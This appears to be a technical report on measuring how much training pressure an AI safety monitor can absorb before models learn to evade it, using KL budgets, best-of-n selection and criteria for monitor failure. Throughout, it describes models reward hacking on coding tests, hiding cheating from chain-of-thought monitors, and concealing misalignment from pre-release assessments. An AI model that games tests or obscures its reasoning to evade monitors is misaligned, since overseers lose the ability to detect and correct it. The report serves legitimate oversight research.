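# Measuring how much optimization pressure a safety monitor can absorb before it breaks

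## Safety monitors and what happens when a model is trained against one

A safety monitor scores what an AI model writes, does or computes internally for signs of misbehaviour, such as rigging a test or deceiving a user. If the monitor flags cheating reliably, the developer can try to train the cheating away by lowering the model's reward each time the monitor raises a flag. But the model can also avoid the penalty by cheating in a way that the monitor misses. The misbehaviour then continues while the evidence the monitor relies on disappears, which researchers call obfuscation.

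A developer who wants to penalize the behavior a good monitor flags needs to know how much of this training the monitor can withstand before it fails. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) raises this problem for coding tasks and advises extreme caution even with light penalties, because it will be hard in practice to tell when a model begins to hide its intent. Finding the limit requires a unit of optimization pressure, a criterion for monitor failure, and measurements that relate the two.

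### What monitors look at

Monitors differ mainly in their input. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second language model can read it. This is useful because the chain of thought may contain a plan to cheat in plain English. OpenAI built such a monitor by giving GPT-4o a simple prompt. The model under training received a partly finished code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass (unit tests are small programs that check whether code does what it should). The monitor received the chain of thought, the intermediate actions such as file edits, and the final output.

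A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. It is often just a weighted sum with a threshold, which researchers fit to labelled examples of, say, honest and deceptive responses. A probe needs access to the model's activations, but it does not depend on the model writing anything incriminating.

An output classifier evaluates only the final answer or submitted code. Reward models, networks that predict which of two responses a person would prefer, also belong to this category. Developers have long trained chatbots against them.

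Any of these monitors can be judged by its recall, the share of real misbehaviour it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable behaviour it flags by mistake. Measuring either rate requires knowing, independently of the monitor, which responses were bad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on monitoring chains of thought in coding, determines this with unit tests that the model under training never receives. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails the withheld ones counts as a hack, short for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the task is scored.

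Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are honest attempts and 100 are hacks. The monitor flags 95 of the hacks and 18 of the honest attempts. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 2%, which most developers would be happy with.

### How a score becomes pressure

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns reward when the room is near the target temperature, and over many trials it repeats the rewarded choices more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and the reward is a number assigned to that response. Training adjusts the policy, which is the model viewed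 as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers that of the rest.

A monitor enters this loop through the reward. In the simplest arrangement,

$$\text{reward} = \text{task score} - \lambda \times \text{monitor score},$$

where λ sets how heavily a flag counts. With λ at zero, the monitor's score has no direct effect on the policy.

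Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without changing the model. The developer draws n responses to one prompt, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. There is no selection when n is 1, but when n is 1,000 the chosen response is an extreme case, which may be because it is good or because the score is flawed.

Both methods optimize a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants. The gold measure is a trusted measure of what the developer wants, used for checking rather than optimization. Human judgement would often be the natural gold measure, but it is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. The paper's stated aim was to predict how much optimization a learned model can safely take, and this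 report asks the same question about safety monitors.

Optimization pressure then means how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards a better proxy score. The usual way to put a number on it is to ask how far the policy has moved from where it started, and the usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q, RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, gives it as

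$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here P is the trained policy, Q is the starting policy, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a policy makes an honest attempt with probability 0.9 and hacks with probability 0.1, and training brings both probabilities to 0.5. The honest outcome contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.29, to the KL divergence, and the hack contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.80, for a total of 0.51 nats. An unchanged policy scores zero. Swapping the original and trained policies in the formula gives 0.37, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on the order. It doesn't depend on what the outcomes mean, so a shift from 10% to 50% in answers that open with a greeting would also come to 0.51 nats. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence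 from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, and Lambert describes research on how best to use a "KL budget", an allowed amount of divergence.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

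The monitor with 95% recall shows how this can happen. Suppose the 95 hacks it catches out of every 100 are open, meaning that the chain of thought mentions the trick, and the 5 it misses are silent. Every hack passes the visible tests, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time. The developer rewards only responses that pass the tests and are not flagged, and after each round the share of each behaviour grows or shrinks in proportion to the reward it earned. These figures are invented and real training is messier, but the arithmetic is exact.

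| Round | KL from start (nats) | Responses the monitor flags | Responses that are hacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.3% | 10.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.1% | 42.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.23 | 0.6% | 71.7% | 0% |

The monitor is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the responses it evaluates are different. Its 95% figure applied only to the hacks that the starting policy produced, and the training rule removed exactly those hacks. Hacking falls at first, from 10% to under 2%, so a developer who stopped after one round would have gained something. After that, the flag rate keeps improving while the behaviour gets worse, which a developer couldn't detect from the flag rate alone.

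How fast silent hacks spread depends on how much more reward they earn than honest work. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time instead of 30%, silent hacks would make up only about 1% of responses after five rounds and would not reach half until the 42nd. *Lecture 9* of the series accompanying the RLHF Book has the slogan "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". That is true in the limit in this invented case, because any advantage compounds. But a developer has to stop training at some point, so the difference between round 5 and round 42 matters much more than the limit.

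The law covers several mechanisms, and they do not all do the same damage. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four of them. In the regressional kind the proxy equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z, so selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score s has an expected true quality of

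$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. That is disappointing but harmless, because true quality still rises whenever the score does.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Optimization pushes responses outside the range of examples used to build the proxy, where the score is less closely related to quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy depends on a feature that accompanies the target but doesn't cause it. For example, a sentence in the chain of thought announcing a hack is excellent evidence of a hack, but deleting the sentence doesn't remove the hack.

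In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this because they judged the models too weak to do it, and they cautioned that their curves might break down once models were strong enough. This caveat matters more for monitors than for ordinary reward models, because monitors are meant to catch behaviour that a capable model might have reason to conceal.

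### Observing and training

A developer can include a monitor's score in the training reward or use the monitor only to observe. A developer who only observes can still act on what the monitor finds. When OpenAI's team noticed a hack during a training run, they fixed the bug in the task that made it possible. Fixing the bug removes that opportunity to cheat, whereas penalizing flagged reasoning also rewards the policy for cheating without revealing it there.

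A developer can also use a monitor in a way that falls between observing and training, by holding it back until training ends and then rejecting models that fail. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that this is not just a gentler form of training. In his example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Every misaligned model that fails the test has a close neighbour that is equally misaligned but passes. If the developer penalizes failure during training, MacDermott expects the result to be aligned about 10% of the time, the same as the base rate, because training will move to the neighbour. He grants that this is an intuition about how training behaves, not a derivation.

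If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea from the list, the set-up does determine the probability that a passing model is aligned. The prior odds of aligned to misaligned are 10 to 90, and a pass multiplies them by 90 to 10, which gives even odds, or 50%. MacDermott gives the analogy of someone who wants to give money to a French speaker and asks strangers to translate a phrase. If that person first puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, the question stays the same, but people who speak no French have a reason to look up the answer.

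The 50% figure assumes that the developer draws each new model without using earlier results. Each draw is then independent, so a pass is as strong evidence of alignment on the twentieth attempt as on the first. Real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and they often want the highest score available instead of a bare pass. MacDermott concedes that this leaves room to overfit to the test, though he thinks the problem is much smaller than with direct training. Rejection also helps less when aligned models are rare and the test separates them poorly from misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, rejection raises the figure to about 2%. One commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less than the example suggests.

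For measurement, it is safest to call a check independent only if it has influenced neither the training nor the choice of model.

Developers can break that rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well. OpenAI had a similar accident, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives a hypothetical example of how a small exposure might matter. The faulty grader affected 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If one episode in a thousand revealed misaligned goals in the chain of thought, and the grader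 marked down exactly those, only about 15 episodes in a million would be penalized. The policy might still stop mentioning such goals, and a general score for how readable its reasoning is would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered this scenario unlikely.

People disagree about how much deliberate training against monitors is acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never do it. In his view, they may train on final outputs, but not on the techniques they use to inspect how a model reached them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a milder position in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), where it asks developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

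The opposing case starts from the fact that all training uses proxies. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many scores that bear on alignment, and argues that it is better to train on some and hold others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that considers outputs, reasoning and internals together, reaches a similar position and quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in support. Nanda sees no principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals; he thinks it depends on empirical facts that nobody yet has. Bronson Schoen replied that it is essential to have a held-out detector, a monitor kept out of training. A developer who trains against behaviour can still inspect the chain of thought and then the activations, but one who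 trains against the activations and sees the bad signs vanish may have no other way to check whether the problem is gone.

Nanda answered that a model's internals are not a single thing, and that another probe may work where one fails. He is less worried about training against a frozen probe, because researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards. His larger concern is refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training, which he thinks would probably make the training more effective but could also leave a model whose activations no probe can easily read.

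## Measuring optimization pressure: KL budgets and other units

Suppose a developer trains a model against a monitor, finds that the monitor still catches misbehaviour afterwards, and wants to tell a colleague how much optimization pressure it withstood. The colleague has a different model and perhaps a different training method, so they need a unit that means the same thing for both setups. There are six obvious candidates.

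| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting policy | How far the distribution over responses has moved | Whether the movement has anything to do with the monitor |
| n in best-of-n | How many candidates compete to be the answer | How much the scores separate them; it has no counterpart in training |
| Training steps | How long the optimizer ran | How far each step went |
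| Weight on the monitor's penalty, λ | What a flag costs relative to task reward | How far the policy moved in response |
| Weight on the KL penalty, β | How strongly training resists movement | How far the policy moved anyway |
| Proxy score reached | How much of the rewarded quantity the policy attained | Whether the improvement was real |

### Steps, weights and scores

The developer chooses the number of steps, λ and β before training starts, which makes them convenient for setting a limit in advance, but none of them measures how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long moved the policy about four times as far in nats. The rate also varied with the model, and their larger policy had a lower KL than the smaller one after the same number of steps. The same problem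 affects OpenAI's coding experiments. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues write of a "low optimization regime" and date events by the fraction of training completed, which a developer with another learning rate or batch size cannot convert into an equivalent point in their own run.

The two weights matter mostly through their ratio. If training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best attainable policy has a known form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

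$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here π_ref is the starting policy and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. If the reward is the task score minus a penalty λ for being flagged, optimizing fully reduces the odds of a flagged response, relative to an unflagged one with the same task score, by a factor of exp(λ/β). With λ = 1, this factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A real run may stop well short of the optimum, in which case the factor overstates the pressure.

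Even the same β can mean different things in different codebases. Training software estimates the KL divergence from samples and can add the estimate to the reward or directly to the loss, which the optimizer minimizes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators in both positions while training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Two of the four combinations trained stably, one was unstable and one collapsed. In the unstable combination, the penalty's average effect on the update is zero, so in expectation a β of 1 restrains the policy no more than a β of 0.

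A fixed β can also be hard to choose. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tried a constant penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) and could not find a value that worked. Once the model discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all. They instead built a network that could not exceed a stated total KL. Gao and colleagues had less trouble with the penalty but saw little benefit from it. In their runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

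The proxy score has the clear advantage of being what training directly optimizes. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against KL, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher gold peak. A safety monitor's flag rate also has a floor. In the invented example of open and silent hacks, the flag rate had almost stopped falling after the first round, and most of the damage came later.

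### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n is the one case where a developer can calculate the KL divergence with pencil and paper. Rank all the responses the starting policy could give by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), because one draw must land there and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winning responses:

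$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since ln u averages −1/n for the winner. This comes to 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 costs sixty times as much computation and adds only about 4 nats.

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that papers treating it as exact could be far off. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, selection can at most pick the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They found the formula accurate when even the most likely response is so improbable that n draws will almost never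 include a repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the upper bound under weaker assumptions.

Ties matter for monitors because many of them only return a flag or no flag. In the invented example, 11.3% of the starting policy's responses are flagged. If we draw 1,000 responses and keep any unflagged one, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true figure is −ln(0.887), or 0.12 nats, because every unflagged response is as good as any other. The number of draws therefore doesn't measure how hard the selection was. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) discusses a softened version of best-of-n that picks among the candidates at random but favours higher scores. Depending on how strongly it favours them, the same n can mean almost no selection or as much as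 ordinary best-of-n.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n on one scale

There is no such formula for a trained policy. Shah and colleagues note that an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible sequence of tokens, so developers sample responses from the trained policy and average the log ratios of their probabilities under the trained and starting policies.

Gao and colleagues argue against applying a KL limit found for best-of-n to reinforcement learning, or the reverse, even though both are measured in nats. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to bring it back down. They attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only chooses among responses that policy already produces, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement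 learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and some of the movement may be unrelated to the reward.

Mroueh's results put this in perspective. If the starting policy's proxy scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with spread σ, then no method can raise the average score by more than

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

At 1.84 nats the ceiling is 1.92σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ, so best-of-n comes close to the ceiling. The same ceiling applies to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning needs many more nats to reach the same score, the extra nats did not raise the score.

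KL works well for comparing runs that use the same optimization method. Gao and colleagues could fit smooth curves to the gold score as a function of KL, and the score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of two sizes. So a KL limit measured on reinforcement learning runs could be informative about similar runs. But if a developer tests a monitor with best-of-n to save compute and finds that it holds up to 5 nats, that result doesn't show that the monitor will hold through a training run of 5 nats. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the mismatch would have made the limit too strict, because reinforcement learning had less effect per nat. In the worst case, the mismatch would make the limit too loose.

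### What a KL budget guarantees

Sort every response into one of two classes: harmful and unflagged, or anything else. Let p be the probability of the harmful, unflagged class under the starting policy and q its probability after training. The KL divergence then splits exactly into four terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_{\text{harmful}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{rest}}.$$

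The last two terms measure how much training has rearranged responses within each class. Neither can be negative, so leaving them out gives a minimum price for moving from p to q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The inequality is standard information theory. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, works through the same decomposition, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the result to how far a model must move to answer a mathematics problem correctly more often. Here the inequality guarantees that a policy kept below the minimum KL divergence needed to reach q has not reached q.

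Suppose that 0.1% of responses are harmful and unflagged at the start. Raising that share to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 × ln(500) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats, so any smaller KL budget rules it out.

Best-of-42 also comes to 2.76 nats. Even if the monitor gives its best scores to these harmful responses, best-of-42 can select one only if it appears among the 42 draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^42, or about 4.1%. Raising that probability to 50% would take 693 draws, or 5.54 nats.

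So the same 2.76 nats can raise the rate of harmful responses to 4% or to 50%. Only about 0.11 nats of the best-of-42 total comes from making harmful responses more common. The rest comes from ranking responses within the harmful and harmless classes. The policy that reaches 50% with the least KL multiplies the probability of every harmful, unflagged response by 500 and roughly halves everything else. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so best-of-42 can't do this. KL is an average of log ratios, so it doesn't show how large any single ratio is. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

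The table gives the highest share of harmful, unflagged responses possible within each budget. Ordinary training is unlikely to find the policy that reaches this share, but a guarantee has to cover that policy too.

| Share at the start | 1 nat | 2.76 nats | 5.91 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 37% | 71% | 100% |
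| 0.0001% | 10% | 24% | 48% | 76% |

These guarantees are weak. Even when the behaviour starts at one response in a million, a budget of one nat allows it to reach about one in ten. To be certain that a 0.1% rate stays under 1%, a developer would need a budget of 0.014 nats, which is less than a tenth of what best-of-two uses and allows hardly any training.

Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, would be a worse measure than KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, a policy gains the most reward by moving probability straight onto the highest-reward actions, even ones the starting policy would never take. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy at least cannot take actions that had zero probability under the starting policy.

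### The starting rate

The guarantee depends on p, the rate of harm that the monitor misses. This rate is hard to measure because the monitor can't detect these cases, so the developer needs an independent check on every response in the sample. The rate may also be very low, which makes a large sample necessary. If about 3,000 independently checked responses contain no missed harm, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million checked responses with no missed harm.

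*ThinkSafe* uses the same split to derive a cruder bound that doesn't require p. Under this bound, the probability of any class of responses can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.014 nats, that allows a rise of 8 percentage points, whereas the bound that uses p allowed less than one. At 2 nats or more, the cruder bound allows any change.

The same model can also have different values of p. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. Turning reasoning on in the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, with no change to the weights. Their training method also adds a safety instruction to each prompt and removes it for evaluation. A KL measured with the instruction present would not limit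 the model's behavior without it, because the bound compares two policies on the same prompts.

Cohen and colleagues argue that we can't assume p is negligible for behaviour no sensible person would produce, even though language models start out as imitators of human text. A good imitator in an unfamiliar situation is uncertain what the person would do, so it assigns some probability to things the person would never do, and reinforcement learning can select for those. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that no computer could run.

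Their experiment had a language model, Mixtral, play both teacher and student in a chat. The teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier, which scored an empty reply as neutral. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back, which earned a steady middling reward. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway toward this behavior. A 10-nat budget can make a behavior certain only if the starting model already shows it at least once in about 22,000 attempts, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the starting model to the 10-nat one about 85% of the time. The experiment didn't involve a safety monitor, and a silent teacher does little harm. But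 the budget limited only how far the teacher could move from the starting model, and the teacher probably ended up further from the people that model imitates.

### Tokens, responses and prompts

All the figures above are for whole responses, but training software often reports KL per token. The KL of a response is the expected sum of its per-token values, so an average of 0.01 nats per token means 2 nats for a 200-token answer and 50 nats for a 5,000-token chain of thought. In the worst case, 50 nats is enough for the trained policy to always do something the starting policy does once in a billion trillion responses.

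The per-token average also doesn't show where the change happens. In the teacher experiment, most of the KL came from the first few replies. Once the conversation had gone quiet, the starting model would also have stayed silent, so continuing in silence added almost no KL. Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer and kept the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the KL per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

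Averages over prompts can mislead in a similar way. A mean of 0.1 nats per response could come from no change on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the remaining 1%. If the harmful behaviour occurs on that 1%, the developer needs to measure the KL on those prompts, but probably doesn't know which they are.

### Pressure that nobody measures

Some of the pressure on a monitor never enters the reward, and the policy's KL divergence is a poor measure of that pressure. For example, OpenAI's team fixed the bugs that its monitor found, but Baker and colleagues point out that this may still select for hacks the monitor misses. Suppose a set of coding tasks contains ten exploitable bugs and the monitor can recognize the exploitation of eight. Once the developer has repaired those eight, any hack that earns reward uses one of the other two, so the monitor's recall on the remaining hacks is zero even though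 its score was never part of the reward.

Baker and colleagues call this a very slight pressure and found no evidence that it pushed their model towards hidden hacks. Their circumstances were favourable, however. In the coding tasks, they had come across few hacks that the monitor failed to flag, although they had not searched systematically, and they spotted one of the two most widespread hacks themselves at about the same time as the monitor did. A team that relied on a weaker monitor alone would leave more hacks undetected.

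Choosing among checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training, has the same effect. If a developer compares 20 of them and releases the one with the fewest flags, the comparison doesn't change that checkpoint's KL from the starting policy, but it does change the chance that the checkpoint got its low score by evading the monitor. If each candidate had a 1% chance of being an evader, the chosen one has at most a 20% chance, since an evader can be chosen only if there is one among the 20. This limit holds even when the checkpoints resemble one another, and it requires only a count of the candidates. The count should include abandoned runs and changes of settings that someone made after looking at the monitor's results.

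Other pressures have no obvious unit to count. Baker and colleagues list several that could make a chain of thought less informative even when the reward includes no monitor. A length penalty might move reasoning from the text into the model's activations. Training the final answers to follow a usage policy might also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If users see summaries of the reasoning when they choose between two responses, their preferences also put some pressure on the reasoning.

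## What it means for a monitor to break

Measuring how much optimization pressure a monitor can withstand also requires a definition of failure, and a monitor can fail by one reasonable definition while doing well by another. In the invented case below, a developer trains a coding model using a monitor as part of the reward, and uses withheld tests to find which responses cheat. The monitor never flags an honest response, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

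| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that cheat | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 95% | 5% |
| Responses the monitor flags | 38% | 1% |
| Responses that cheat unflagged | 2% | 19% |

Cheating has halved and the flags have almost vanished, so a developer who saw only the flags would probably be pleased. But unflagged cheating has risen more than ninefold. There are four criteria a developer could use to decide whether the monitor has broken:

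- Recall falls at a fixed false-positive rate.
- The rate of unflagged misbehaviour rises.
- The gold measure passes its turning point, where it stops improving and starts to fall.
- The monitor's score no longer distinguishes a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained a model until 86.3% of its solutions were hacks and the monitor's recall was 1.4%. The false-positive rate was 2.9%, so the monitor was about twice as likely to flag an honest solution as a hacked one. Comparing two methods of repairing the model's reasoning also requires both rates. One raised recall to 54.5% with a false-positive rate of 20.1%, while the other raised it to only 37.4% but with a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

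Most monitors return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a response is flagged. Suppose that before training, hacks score 0.9 on average, honest responses score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If training lowers the hacks' average to 0.4, nearly all of them pass, but a threshold of 0.25 would catch most of them again. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, which reports experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, calls such a monitor "evaded". It reserves "degraded" for a monitor whose scores separate hacks from honest responses less well than before, which changing the threshold can't fix.

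In one of those runs, a strong monitor that was not used in the reward degraded without being fooled. The policy had come to insist that all its code was excellent, and the monitor began giving honest solutions higher suspicion scores too. The gap between the average scores of hacks and honest responses shrank from 3.75 standard deviations to 1.25. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random honest response, fell from 0.996 to 0.810. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, recall at a 5% false-positive rate falls from 98% to about 35%.

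Other common summaries can hide a collapse. In the invented example, the monitor's accuracy drops from 98% to 81%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 80% on the trained model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, rejects both accuracy and F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Both can change when misbehaviour becomes more or less common, even if the monitor is as good as before. A monitor that is right about 99% of hacks and 99% of honest responses has an F1 of 0.99 when half the responses are hacks and 0.66 when 1% are. Guan and colleagues instead multiply recall by the share of honest responses the monitor does not flag. In the invented example, that product falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

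### Filtering without learning

Suppose the developer doesn't train the model but discards every flagged response. Of 100 responses, 40 are bad, and the monitor catches 38 of them with no false alarms. That leaves 62 responses, of which 2 are bad. The share of bad responses has fallen from 40% to 3.2%, but the monitor's recall on the remaining 62 is zero, because the developer has removed everything it could catch. The monitor and the model are unchanged and the output is much safer, so a drop in recall alone cannot define breaking.

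The rate of unflagged misbehaviour is a better measure in this case. Before filtering, 2 of every 100 responses were bad and unflagged. If the developer replaces each discarded response with a new one that passes, the rate rises slightly, to 3.2 per 100. Filtering can't raise it further because the ratio of bad to good among unflagged responses stays at 2 to 60.

In the trained model the ratio is 19 to 80, so training must have done more than filter out flagged samples. Baker and colleagues also explain that rejecting flagged samples leaves whatever bad behaviour the monitor misses, while reinforcement learning can also change the proportions of good and bad behaviour among unflagged samples, depending on which is easier to learn and earns more reward.

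### Passing the turning point

The table of the trained model has only two columns, so it can't show whether the gold measure has passed its turning point. If the gold measure is the share of responses that don't cheat, it has improved from 60% to 80%. It may have improved steadily, or it may have reached 90% halfway through training and then got worse. A developer needs to measure it at several checkpoints to tell which happened.

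In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a small coding task with a monitor in the reward. Hacking fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned once the model had learned to fool the monitor.

The gold measure could also stop improving without getting worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law and contrasts it with a strong form, where further optimization does harm. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often the proxy and the true goal differ by very large amounts. The weak form is much less serious because it only wastes some of the developer's compute.

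Whether a monitor appears to have broken also depends on the gold measure. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. Under their heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model learned to return only incorrect answers. A developer who used the hacking rate as the gold measure could mistake this for success, but would see the failure by measuring the share of problems solved.

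### Honest models and hiding models

The last criterion is whether the monitor's flag rate distinguishes models that cheat from models that don't. If the monitor's recall falls to its false-positive rate, say 5%, it flags 5% of responses whether the model cheats never, sometimes or always, so the developer can't tell from the flag rate which kind of model they have. When recall fell to near zero in OpenAI's coding experiment, Baker and colleagues could recognize the hidden cheating only because they had a separate way to detect it.

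Selection among models can cause the same problem without any change in the monitor. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats training as pruning, which removes the models that the monitor catches and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Suppose that 60% of the models a developer might end up with are aligned, 30% are misaligned and get caught, and 10% are misaligned and hide well enough to pass. After pruning, the chance of an aligned model is 86% and that of a successful hider is 14%. Both have gone up, and the odds between them are still six to one. The monitor was useful for removing the 30%, but another clean result from it would not help the developer tell which of the two remaining kinds they have. The essay also considers generalization, the possibility that training makes a model better behaved in general, which pruning leaves out.

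Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to the assessments developers run before releasing a model. If a misaligned model could recognize the assessment and conceal its misalignment, a clean result is weak evidence of alignment. In theory, a developer could measure how well the model can evade detection and use that to decide how much to trust the result.

### Selection, shift and learned obfuscation

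Recall can fall for at least three reasons, and they call for different responses.

In loss through selection, the monitor had blind spots before training began, and training removed the hacks it could detect. A large, independently labelled sample from the starting model would already contain the kind of hack that later dominates.

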